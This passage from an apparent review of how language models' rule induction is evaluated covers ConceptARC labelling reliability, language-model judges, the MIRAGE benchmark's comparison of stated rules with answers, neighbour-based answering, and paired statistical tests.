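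When the puzzles were shown as images, more reasoning effort made almost no difference unless o3 could also use Python. At medium effort without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 30.4% of the puzzles but drew only 5.6% of the grids correctly. Adding Python multiplied the share of correct grids by five and raised the share of intended rules by about ten percentage points. o3 often used image-processing libraries to read the pictures, so Python probably helped more with reading and drawing grids than with induction.

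### How reliable the labels are

One member of the team labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases. To measure reliability, four annotators also labelled 192 rules independently. On average, a pair of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

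Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each annotator used the labels at their usual rates but assigned them at random. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies that c was about 49% and means that the annotators achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement over chance. This level of agreement is good enough to compare large groups of rules, but any single label is open to dispute.

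A model may also state a different rule when given the same puzzle again. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, with text input, medium effort and no Python. The totals barely changed between runs, but only 54% to 56% of the grids received the same rule label all three times. Some of these changes may come from the annotators, since two people often label the same rule differently. Either way, one reply is weak evidence about how a model handles a particular puzzle.

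The human data have larger gaps. The 2023 study collected rules only for correct grids, so it is unknown how often people found the rule but drew the grid wrongly. For about 19% of the correct grids, the rule was missing or could not be classified. The 7% figure for unintended or incorrect rules includes these cases in the total, and excluding them raises it to 9%. If people used unintended or incorrect rules in all of these cases, which is unlikely, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

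People also never saw the digits that stood for colours, so they could not have built rules on them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they received the puzzles as text, which nobody has tested. When o3 received the puzzles as images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, which partly answers this objection. However, o3 could use Python to turn the images into numbers.

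### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

A rule that fits every demonstration is arguably a good answer, even if the designer intended a different one. Beger and colleagues accept much of this argument. They do not call such rules incorrect, and they note that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be useful, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They object to what others have concluded from high scores. ARC, the older collection on which ConceptARC is modelled, was meant to test humanlike abstraction, and a correct grid does not show that a model used such abstraction.

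Their data also support a more practical reply, which is that o3's unintended rules fitted the demonstrations but often failed on the next input. With text and Python, o3 produced a correct grid in 264 of the 275 cases (96%) where it stated the intended rule, but in only 76 of the 137 (55%) where it stated an unintended one. The puzzles where o3 stated unintended rules may also have been harder. However, its grid matched its stated rule in 98% of the cases that the team could assess, so careless application explains few of these failures.

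Some unintended rules also give the right answer on the test grid. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the one at the bottom of the pile. It chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works on the demonstrations and all three test grids because the shape at the bottom is partly covered. It would fail if a shape higher up were full of holes.

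In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete any magenta cell that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. If a solid block of nine magenta cells lay outside any other shape, this rule would delete the outer eight and leave the middle one, whereas a rule about whole objects would delete the entire block.

To test whether models depend on the digits in ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&" in two sets of puzzles. On the older set, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so a solver that ignored the digits' numerical values should have done equally well, unless the symbols were harder to read.

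When a puzzle's demonstrations fit more than one rule, the label "unintended" measures how closely the model's concepts match the designer's, not whether the model can infer a general rule.

### Using a language model as the judge

Human labelling is slow, and Beger and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could replace it. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, gave a similar job to GPT-5-mini. Language models wrote the puzzles in this benchmark as Python functions, and the tested models had to explain their rule and give an answer. GPT-5-mini received the true rule, the correct answer and the model's reply, and sorted correct answers into three classes:

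- **True generalization:** the model found the simplest and most general rule.
- **Inferior rule:** its rule works but is needlessly complicated or specific.
- **Surface fitting:** it reached the answer through faulty logic or pattern matching, without stating a valid general rule.

For example, suppose the demonstrations are [1,2] → [2,4] and [3,4] → [6,8]. "Double each element" belongs in the first class. "Multiply the first element by 2, then the second by 2" belongs in the second, although the two rules give the same output for every list of two numbers and differ only on longer lists.

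Ma and colleagues justify the preference for simple rules with a formula. Let C be the set of rules that fit the demonstrations, and let K(r) be the length of the shortest program that expresses rule r. The best rule is

r* = the rule r in C with the smallest K(r)

No program can compute K for every rule, so GPT-5-mini has to judge simplicity from the wording. Counting words would be a poor substitute. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), people chose which of three hypotheses best combined explanation with brevity. A method based on length matched their choice 51% of the time, compared with 79% for a purpose-built measure.

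Ma and colleagues also require every puzzle's function to have an inverse that recovers the input, which they say guarantees a unique solution. This requirement guarantees that the true rule gives one output for each input, but the demonstrations may still not identify that rule. Doubling has an inverse, for example, but many more complicated formulas also fit the two demonstrations above.

To check GPT-5-mini's judgments, a computer science student labelled 90 correct answers without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed on 76 (84.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. Beger and colleagues' annotators had almost the same raw agreement but a lower kappa, because Ma and colleagues sampled 30 answers from each class, which reduced chance agreement to a third. With only one student, the check cannot measure how much two people would have disagreed. GPT-5-mini had also written some of the puzzles and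 was one of the models tested, so it sometimes judged its own reasoning. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is equivalent to a human judge.

Other researchers have reported similar or better agreement. The judge in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which scores rules from 0 to 2, agreed with two people about as well as the two agreed with each other. Judging reasoning seems to be harder than judging answers. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions governed by written rules, automatic labels matched human reviewers on every final decision but on only 81.5% of judgements about how the model had combined the rule's conditions.

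A judge can also be too lenient with vague wording. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes an invented chess piece that moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The paper reports that a model wrote that the piece "moves straight and then one square diagonally", and GPT-4o accepted this as a match. But the model's version leaves out how far the piece may go before it turns.

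### Errors that lean one way

An agreement rate does not show whether a judge's errors cancel out. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two language models to judge whether replies followed documented cultural norms. Each agreed with people about 86% of the time but was stricter than they were in about 86% of the disagreements, so the judges accepted about 49% of the replies, while people accepted 59%. Newer models can also be stricter than people. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of answers about geography, Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, gave the harsher label in 65% of its disagreements with a human annotator. Neither study concerns rule induction, but a model judging rules could err in the same way.

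The effect on rule accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose that the true rule accuracy is r, and that the judge accepts a share a of the correct rules and a share b of the wrong ones. The measured rule accuracy is

m = ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose a model finds the correct rule on 90% of problems, always applies it correctly, and never answers correctly without it. Its answer accuracy is also 90%. A strict judge that accepts no wrong rules but rejects a fifth of the correct ones would report a rule accuracy of 72%. The judge's errors would account for the whole 18-point gap, but the tester might conclude that the model often reached the right answer without the rule.

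A tester who has people mark a sample of the rules can estimate a and b and correct the score:

r = (m − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.8, b = 0 and m = 0.72, this gives back 90%. The sample has to include enough correct and wrong rules to estimate both rates. The tester should also check that the rates are similar for each model, because a judge biased toward one model's style could change the ranking.

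### Giving the rule to a second solver

Another way to judge a rule is to see whether someone else can use it. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, turned 400 ARC puzzles into a game for two people:

1. The describer sees the demonstrations and writes what the input will look like, how large the output should be and how to produce it.
2. The describer solves a test grid. If the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the description.
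3. The builder sees only the description and a new input, and has to draw the output.

Describers passed the second step about 75% of the time on average. Builders succeeded about 50% of the time, although every description they received came from someone who had solved the puzzle. Describers had seen the demonstrations and could fill gaps in their own wording from memory, but builders could not. Some builders may also have understood the description but made a mistake while drawing.

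For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88%, at least one description led a builder to the correct grid. People can therefore put most of the rules into words, but 88% is not the success rate of a typical description. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts per puzzle would be enough to reach 87.5%.

In a sample of phrases from successful descriptions, comments on which concepts mattered and checks that the builder could use were about as common as the instructions themselves. A program-writing system from 2021 that received only these descriptions solved at most one of 183 puzzles. Current language models would probably do much better, but the people who wrote the descriptions had clearly relied on the reader's common sense.

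In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced both people with language models. One model reads three examples of a task and writes a strategy, and a second model receives only the strategy and a new question. Unlike the program-writing model in Parab and colleagues' study, the second model never sees the examples, so it cannot repair a bad rule by doing the induction again. The table shows the share of correct answers for different pairs of Qwen3 models, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

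| Model that wrote the strategy | 1.7B model applies it | 4B model applies it | 8B model applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.5% | 18.5% | 15.9% |
| 4B | 13.3% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| 8B | 14.6% | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 14B | 13.2% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

Changing the model that applied a strategy affected the score more than changing the model that wrote it. The 14B model's strategies scored from 13.2% to 20.8% depending on which model applied them, while strategies written by different models never differed by more than 2.8 points when the same model applied them. The 14B model's strategies ranked last when the smallest model applied them, but almost tied for first when the 4B model did.

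The models that applied the strategies had to answer without showing their working, which probably held them back. On numerical tasks, models answered 15.9% correctly with strategies alone and 69.6% when they also reasoned step by step. When they reasoned step by step from the examples without a strategy, they answered 57.3% correctly. The low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the strategies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate bad strategies from bad execution.

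They also found that extra training on good examples raised the share of strategies in the required format from 7% to 62% on familiar kinds of task, but did not increase the number of correct answers. A judge that rewards clear presentation could easily mistake the better formatting for better induction.

### What each judge misses

The three kinds of judge are likely to treat the same rule differently.

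| Stated rule | Trained annotators | Language model with a rubric | Second solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right idea with a detail missing, like the chess move | May supply the detail without noticing | May accept it, as GPT-4o did | Has to guess the detail, and may guess right |
| Unintended rule that works on the test inputs, like Claude's density rule | Label it unintended | Depends on whether the rubric asks about the concept or only the fit | Gives the right outputs, so the rule passes |
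| Correct rule that takes many steps | Accept it | Probably accepts it, unless it marks down long rules | May make a mistake, so the rule fails |
| Copy of the demonstrations | Reject it | Should reject it | May infer the rule from the copy, so it passes |

A tester can reduce the second solver's errors by removing copied demonstrations from the rule and choosing inputs on which likely unintended rules give different answers. Two control conditions help to interpret the score. In one, the solver receives a carefully worded version of the intended rule, and in the other it receives no rule.

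Suppose the solver gets 80% of the outputs right with the intended rules, 5% with no rule and 50% with the model's rules. The model's rules then provide (50 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 60%, of the benefit of the intended rules. This figure equals the share of the model's rules that are correct only if every rule is either as good as the intended one or no help, and if the correct rules are no easier to apply than the rest. A misleading rule can do worse than no rule, and a partly correct one can work on some inputs, so the tester still needs to read a sample of the rules.

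## Comparing rule scores with answer scores on the same problems

When a model's stated rules and its answers are scored on the same problems, the difference between the two scores gives some evidence of how the model reached its answers. Li and colleagues built MIRAGE in 2024 to make this comparison and used it to test models from 2023 and 2024.

### How MIRAGE builds its problems

A program draws each rule at random from five operations on a list of whole numbers from 0 to 9.

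| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Writes the sum of some elements into a position | [x,y,z] → [x,x+y,z] |
| Copy | Writes one element over another | [x,y,z] → [x,x,z] |
| Map | Multiplies an element by a fixed number and adds another | [x,y,z] → [x,ky+b,z] |
| Pad | Replaces elements with a fixed number | [x,y,z] → [x,c,c] |
| Swap | Exchanges elements | [x,y,z] → [z,y,x] |

The program also picks the positions at random. It then generates the demonstrations, removes duplicates, and allows each problem at most one uninformative demonstration, such as one whose output equals its input.

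The same rule can appear in four scenarios. It can appear in plain lists of numbers, in short stories, such as one about a trader who exchanges chairs, tables and pens by a fixed rule, or in the inputs and outputs of a Python function. The fourth scenario replaces the numbers with the letters a to j, so that adding becomes joining letters and multiplying becomes repeating them.

Each problem has two tasks with separate prompts. In one, the model gets the demonstrations and must write the rule in a fixed form, such as [A,B,C] followed by an arrow and three expressions. In the other, it gets the same demonstrations with a test input and must write the output. Neither prompt lists the five operations, and both require a strict format with no room for written reasoning. The table gives rule accuracy, then answer accuracy, with five demonstrations per problem and 500 questions per test.

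| Model | Lists of 3 | Stories, 3 items | Code, 3 numbers | Strings of 3 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% / 68% | 32% / 37% | 38% / 61% | 32% / 56% | 33% / 42% |
| GPT-4 | 47% / 68% | 29% / 37% | 41% / 61% | 28% / 57% | 46% / 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% / 79% | 35% / 45% | 34% / 62% | 46% / 58% | 24% / 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% / 30% | 11% / 15% | 19% / 25% | 19% / 25% | 16% / 9% |

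Answer accuracy is higher than rule accuracy almost everywhere. The scores for lists of eight are harder to interpret, because more than one rule may fit the demonstrations. If each output element is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, a list of eight has nine unknowns per output element. There are only five demonstrations, so infinitely many formulas fit. A list of three has four unknowns per output element, which five demonstrations are usually enough to determine.

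### What the gap proves

Let a be the share of problems that the model answers correctly, r the share for which it states a correct rule, and s the share on which it does both. The share that it answers correctly without a correct stated rule is a − s. Every problem counted in s has a correct stated rule, so s cannot be larger than r. Therefore

a − s ≥ a − r

For GPT-4o on lists of three, a − r is 0.68 − 0.41 = 0.27. It answered at least 27% of the problems correctly without stating a correct rule, which is about 40% of its correct answers. The true figure is 27% only if GPT-4o answered correctly every time it stated the correct rule. It could be as high as 59%, the share of problems for which the stated rule was wrong. With 500 problems, sampling error could shift the 27% by at most about 8 points in either direction.

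When rule accuracy is the higher score, the bound is zero and we learn very little from the comparison. GPT-4 scored 46% for rules and 42% for answers on lists of eight, so anywhere from none to all of its correct answers could have come with correct rules.

The bound applies only to stated rules. GPT-4o may have used a correct rule that it failed to write down, or applied a wrong rule that happened to work on the test input. If it always applied its stated rule correctly, and its wrong rules gave the right output for 46% of inputs, its answer accuracy would be 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.46, or 68%, and wrong rules would account for the whole gap. But 46% is probably too high. In Parab and colleagues' study of hypothesis search, programs that fitted the demonstrations but came with a wrong rule in words gave the right test output 29% of the time. At that rate, GPT-4o's answer accuracy would be 58%,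 and ten points of the gap would remain unexplained.

### Corrupting, adding and translating demonstrations

An answer might be easier to guess than a rule. Li and colleagues tested this by altering one of three demonstrations so that it broke the rule, then measuring what share of its accuracy each model lost on 100 list problems.

| Model | Rule accuracy, before and after | Share lost | Answer accuracy, before and after | Share lost |
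|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% → 13% | 74% | 66% → 15% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% → 7% | 81% | 65% → 22% | 66% |

They conclude from the similar losses that the answer task is no easier than the rule task. But the losses show only that the models used the demonstrations in both tasks. A solver who adjusts the output of a similar demonstration also depends on the demonstrations, but may still find it easier to produce one answer than a complete rule.

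The losses are also larger than they would be if GPT-4o had relied only on the most similar of the three demonstrations. That demonstration would be corrupted about a third of the time, but GPT-4o lost more than three quarters of its correct answers. It must usually have drawn on several demonstrations, either to find a rule or to decide how to adjust the output of the most similar one.

In another test, the researchers added demonstrations one at a time and recorded how many each model needed to first give a correct rule and to first give a correct answer. Li and colleagues argue in their slides that a model that reasons by rules should usually find the rule no later than the answer. On most of 100 problems with five-item lists, the correct answer came first.

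Counting demonstrations until the first success favours answers over rules, because a lucky answer ends the count. If a model that hasn't worked out the rule has a 20% chance of answering correctly each time, and its attempts are independent, it has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts. A model is much less likely to write a whole rule by luck. A fairer measure would be the number of demonstrations after which the model stays correct on several test inputs.

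The researchers also showed the demonstrations in one scenario and the test input in another. Accuracy was highest when the scenarios matched, and models transferred rules between lists and code better than between either of these and stories. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not form abstract rules. But a model that has induced the rule for [A,B,C] must still map those letters, in order, to chairs, tables and pens. Supplying the rule in list form and asking about a story would show how much this translation lowers accuracy.

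A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the form of the rule also matters. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B on 8,000 problems, each copy in a single scenario. The copy trained on lists and the copy trained on code both answered 80% of code problems correctly, but the first gave the correct rule for only 34% of them, compared with 86% for the second. Training on lists carried over to answering code problems but much less to writing the rule as a Python function.

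### Answering from a neighbour

To study neighbour-based reasoning, Li and colleagues measure the distance between a demonstration's input x and the test input t by the largest difference in any position:

d(x, t) = max |xₖ − tₖ|, over all positions k

The distance from [3,3,7] to [3,4,7] is 1, and the distance from [1,5,2] to [3,4,7] is 5, because the last elements differ by 5. All five operations are continuous, so nearby inputs have fairly close outputs. A solver still needs to adjust the neighbour's output, since Map can turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 9.

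A test of whether models rely on neighbours used problems in which every demonstration was of the same type, defined by a chosen radius. In a full neighbour, every element is within the radius of the matching element in the test input. In a partial neighbour, only some are, and in a distant demonstration, none are. The table shows GPT-4o's answer accuracy with five demonstrations, five-element lists and a radius of 1.

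| Demonstrations | Lists | Stories | Code | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full neighbours | 84% | 52% | 84% | 63% |
| Partial neighbours | 69% | 35% | 72% | 50% |
| Distant | 49% | 23% | 57% | 36% |
| Random | 66% | 36% | 71% | 46% |

Similar demonstrations helped. The effect was less consistent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 50% on lists with three distant demonstrations and 49% with three random ones, but 76% with full neighbours.

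Close neighbours cannot explain much of the original 27-point gap, because they rarely occur by chance. Two random digits from 0 to 9 have a 28% chance of differing by at most 1, so a random list of three digits has about a 2% chance of being a full neighbour. With five demonstrations per problem, only about one problem in ten includes a full neighbour. If the models answered the other problems from neighbours, they must have used more distant or partial ones.

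The researchers also tried three other distance measures and found that removing neighbours defined by these measures hardly changed the scores. They see this as support for their own measure. But their "distant" type excludes any demonstration with even one close element, whereas a limit on overall distance excludes very few random demonstrations when the radius is small. The comparison may therefore reflect how many demonstrations each definition removes more than which distance the models use.

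Li and colleagues tested how far the help from neighbours extends by giving GPT-4o five more test inputs for each problem it had answered correctly. They call the average accuracy on these inputs the deductive density. With full neighbours as demonstrations, deductive density was above 90% in one setting when the new inputs were within 1 of the original. It fell as the new inputs got farther from the original, to around 50% in another setting that covered the whole range. More widely spread demonstrations helped over a larger area.

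Neighbour-based answering would produce this pattern, whereas a correct rule works equally well everywhere. But deductive density is an average, like raw accuracy, so a score of 50% could also mean that GPT-4o had a general rule for half the problems and nothing useful for the rest.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a sharper test, in which copying the nearest demonstration and following the rule lead to different answers. One prompt assigns the ending "or" to "big", "um" to "one" and "nak" to "many". It shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open models assigned to the two answers:

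P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(rule's answer)]

Six models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. The prompt defines the endings, so the test measures how a model uses supplied definitions more than whether it can induce them. MIRAGE could use the same design by choosing test inputs for which adjusting a neighbour gives a wrong answer.

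### Whether the models are "poor rule-based reasoners"

Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor rule-based reasoners and good neighbour-based ones. Their results with different prompting methods are the best evidence for judging this conclusion. The table shows GPT-4o's rule accuracy followed by its answer accuracy, on 200 questions per test.

| Prompt | Lists | Stories | Code | Strings |
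|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, no solved examples | 46% / 76% | 43% / 72% | 39% / 46% | 47% / 70% |
| Separate tasks, five solved examples | 63% / 76% | 59% / 77% | 55% / 54% | 52% / 78% |
| State a rule, then use it | 46% / 56% | 46% / 57% | 33% / 42% | 22% / 65% |
| Reason in writing before replying | 50% / 57% | 47% / 55% | 34% / 39% | 52% / 62% |

When GPT-4o had to state a rule and then use it, the gap between its answer accuracy and rule accuracy on lists shrank from 30 points to about 10, entirely because its answers got worse. Its rule accuracy stayed at 46%. GPT-4o may have been finding some answers by another method and lost them when it had to rely on a wrong rule, which would support Li and colleagues. Alternatively, writing out the rule may have disrupted the answer in some other way. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports a smaller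 drop. When a model also had to state its rule while classifying objects, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on simpler logical rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on more complex ones.

The row with five solved examples fits the conclusion less well. The examples raised rule accuracy on lists by 17 points and left answer accuracy unchanged, so the gap fell from 30 points to 13. On code problems, the gap disappeared. It seems that GPT-4o could find many of these rules but needed examples of what kind of rule to write and how to write it. A tester who used only the first prompt would have counted those cases as failures of induction.

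Scores also varied between experiments. Without solved examples, GPT-4o answered 37% of story problems correctly in the main experiment and 72% in this one, so the size of any single gap is uncertain.

Li and colleagues looked again at problems GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered correctly from distant demonstrations only. When they told the models to state a rule and use it, both were right on about 74% of these problems. The researchers infer that models rely more on rules when they have no neighbours to use. Because the models had already solved these problems, 74% is probably an overestimate for such problems in general. Even so, the result suggests the models could often work from a rule when they had to.

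Evidence from inside models also indicates that a model can contain components for following abstract rules and still answer badly. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced components for abstraction, induction and retrieval in three families of models and found that they were already working before the models became accurate. When Wessel inserted internal activity from a prompt with more demonstrations into a model processing a prompt with only one, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%.

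MIRAGE supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. Under short prompts without written reasoning, models from 2023 and 2024 often answered correctly without stating a correct rule, and similar demonstrations helped them. The controls do not show that the models lacked the rule in all these cases. The slides also contrast the models with people, but the study reports no human scores on the same problems.

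### When answers lag behind rules

In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared three ways of giving a model a task: showing it examples, adding the true rule to the examples, and having it infer a rule and then apply it. One problem set used 40 functions of the form y = ax + b, with five demonstrations and one test input per question.

GPT-4-turbo answered 30% of the questions correctly from the examples alone, but 96% when the prompt also stated the function. The functions it inferred and selected for itself were consistently correct, so its low score did not come from an inability to find the rule.

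The numbers in these problems make it very difficult to guess an answer from a nearby example. In one problem, the demonstrations include 9 → 167 and 4 → 67, and the test input is 15. The function is y = 20x − 13, so the answer is 287, which is 120 more than the nearest output. To answer directly, the model has to find the function and do the multiplication without writing out any steps. MIRAGE uses small numbers and often leaves some elements unchanged, so a model can more easily get an answer right without the complete rule.

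Liu and colleagues also checked whether models got the rule and the answer right on the same questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the linear functions, the correlation was 0.0013, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no link. This is surprising because easy functions should have helped with both tasks and produced some positive correlation. The researchers could not calculate the correlation for GPT-4-turbo because its selected rules hardly varied in correctness.

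The second set of problems used an invented language in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" means that the previous colour appears twice. GPT-4-turbo inferred the meanings of colour words correctly between 68% and 92% of the time, depending on the word and how it chose among its guesses. For the two words that meant repetition, it was correct between 6% and 23% of the time. Yet it translated better with its own partly wrong rules than with the correct ones. The correlation between inferring a word's meaning and correctly translating sentences that contained it was mostly weak and sometimes negative.

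The third task was translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. A word list and a grammar summary did not help most models much, and the rules the models inferred themselves usually did not help either.

Comparing averages across models can hide such mismatches. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on problems combining images and text, and found that models with better rules also gave better answers. The paper concludes that inducing the correct rule improves the answer, but stronger models might do better at both tasks without using the rule to answer. The paper's prompting experiment is more direct evidence. Telling a small model to infer and apply a rule raised its average accuracy from 20% to 40% on one benchmark and from 27% to 40% on another, the opposite of what happened to GPT-4o's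 answers on MIRAGE.

### Why the published conclusions conflict

MIRAGE (Li and colleagues) and SolverLearner (Cheng and colleagues) seem to reach opposite conclusions about deduction because the word means answering from demonstrations in MIRAGE and applying a supplied rule in SolverLearner.

| Study | What the prompt reveals about the rule | What the study compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
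| MIRAGE | The form in which to write it | Stated rules and answers from demonstrations | Answers are usually better |
| SolverLearner | Its family, such as addition in an unknown base | Rules run by a computer and supplied rules applied by the model | Induced rules usually do better |
| An Incomplete Loop, linear functions | The form y = ax + b, when asking for a rule | Answers with and without the true function | Supplying the function helps greatly |

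Weak application would strengthen the case that models answer without the rule, because more of their correct answers would have to come from problems where they didn't state the correct rule. On MIRAGE's three-element lists, GPT-4o stated the correct rule for 41% of problems and answered 68% correctly. If it always applied those rules correctly, it must also have answered 46% of the remaining problems correctly. If it applied them correctly only 60% of the time, that figure rises to 74%. On MIRAGE, the first case is probably closer to the truth, since GPT-4o made no mistakes in a separate test of the arithmetic.

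The studies also report different results for induction, and the definitions of deduction do not explain the difference. GPT-4 found every rule in SolverLearner but stated fewer than half of the rules for MIRAGE's three-element lists. These results are compatible because the tests differed. SolverLearner told the model which family of rules to consider, gave eight examples instead of five, and used a few familiar rules. MIRAGE drew many rules at random and did not name the operations.

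### A paired comparison, step by step

A tester can avoid most of these problems by recording both results for every problem and planning the comparison in advance.

1. **Use the same demonstrations for both tasks.** Show the model how to write a rule, using a solved example with a different rule. Ask for the rule and the answers in separate prompts, then repeat the test with both in one reply to see whether stating the rule changes the answers.
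2. **Give each rule several test inputs.** Suppose that a model passes a problem if it answers at least four of five inputs correctly. A model that applies the right rule with 95% reliability passes 98% of the time. One whose wrong rule works on 46% of inputs passes only 14% of the time, if its successes are independent.
3. **Include distant test inputs.** Use a wider range of numbers if necessary, and choose inputs for which copying or adjusting a neighbour gives a wrong answer. Score near and distant inputs separately.
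4. **Measure a guessing baseline.** Write a program that answers by copying or adjusting the nearest demonstration. Also run the model's wrong rules on the test inputs, to see how often they give the right output.
5. **Compare the scores with a paired test.** Count each problem once, because several answers to the same problem are not independent evidence.

The following results are invented. They cover 100 problems, each with five near and five distant test inputs, and the model states one rule per problem.

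| Test inputs | Rule right, answers pass | Rule right, answers fail | Rule wrong, answers pass | Rule wrong, answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 38 | 4 | 28 | 30 |
| Distant | 36 | 6 | 11 | 47 |

Rule accuracy is 42% in both rows. The model passes 66% of the problems on near inputs and 47% on distant ones, so the gap between the pass rate and rule accuracy falls from 24 points to 5. The paired table also shows that the model passed 28 problems on near inputs and 11 on distant ones without stating a correct rule. The pass rate and rule accuracy alone would have shown only that these numbers were at least 24 and 5.

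McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It ignores the problems on which the rule and the answers were both right or both wrong. If the model were equally good at both tasks, each remaining problem would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. With m such problems, of which the smaller group contains c, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

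p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,c)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i problems out of m. On near inputs, the split is 28 to 4 and p is about 0.00002, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On distant inputs, the split is 11 to 6 and p is about 0.33, so the data do not show a difference between the scores.

The second result does not mean that the model always used its stated rule on distant inputs, since it still passed 11 problems without a correct rule. If the split had been 20 to 20, the gap would have been zero, even though the rule and the answers would have disagreed on 40 problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in *Patterns Over Principles*, when they corrupted some demonstrations and ran the models' rules as code. Accuracy did not change, but only 70% of problems had the same result before and after, so about 15% must have changed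 from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have occurred on a second run without corruption, so a tester should also repeat the unchanged test.

The guessing baseline helps explain the 28 problems in the invented example. Suppose the model's own wrong rules pass 9 of these problems when a program runs them, and adjusting the nearest demonstration passes another 13. The model could have solved those 22 without the correct rule, although the baseline does not prove that it did. The other 6 are the best places to look for a rule the model used but did not state.

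## Rules a model follows but cannot state, and rules it states but does not follow

Rule accuracy underestimates a model's ability to induce rules if the model uses rules it cannot put into words. It is also a poor guide to the model's answers if the model writes a correct rule but answers by some other method.

People sometimes follow rules they cannot state. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber had participants memorise strings of letters that followed an invented grammar. They could then classify new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical better than chance, although they could not explain the grammar. Reber called this implicit learning. Critics later argued that participants might only have remembered which letters often appeared together, which would be enough to classify many strings correctly. An unstated rule or a shortcut of this kind could also explain why a language model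 answers well but cannot state a rule.

### Stated rules and labels on logical concepts

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave language models a task that Piantadosi and colleagues had designed for people. The solver has to learn the rule behind an invented adjective, such as "wudsy". It sees a set of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape, decides which of them are wudsy, and then receives the correct labels before the next set. Of the 112 rules, 34 were Boolean, meaning they combined an object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 were first-order and could also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the roughly 75 objects presented for each rule.

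| Solver | Boolean rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |

The scores for first-order rules are less impressive than they look. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 70.9% on a shorter version of the task, so a model can apparently get most labels right without learning much about the rule.

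The researchers then had GPT-4 state its current rule before it labelled each new set, and translated the stated rules into Python. The first two figures for first-order rules come from a sample of one fifth of those rules.

| Measure | Boolean rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that agree with its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Labels already shown that the stated rule gets right | 90.1% | 76.6% |
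| Problems on which the final rule was fully correct | 44.1% | 0% |

On 34 Boolean concepts, GPT-4 labelled objects about as well as people did but stated a fully correct rule for only 15. Some of its wrong rules were nearly right. When the true rule was "every shape except circles that are not blue", GPT-4 wrote "rectangle or triangle", which leaves out blue circles but gives the right label for 93% of the objects.

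GPT-4's labels also agreed with its stated rules far more often than chance would explain. On first-order rules, its late labels were right 68.7% of the time when it had to state a rule, and the rules were right about 76.6% of the time. If these errors were independent, the labels and rules would agree on only about 60% of objects. They agreed on 95.5%, which means that many of GPT-4's wrong labels must have matched what its wrong rules required.

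Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's rules and labels probably come from a common representation inside the model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 followed the rule it had just written. It may label objects differently when nobody asks for a rule, and its labels were more accurate in that condition. There is also no human figure to compare with the 44.1%. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to be applying.

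### Rules learned in training

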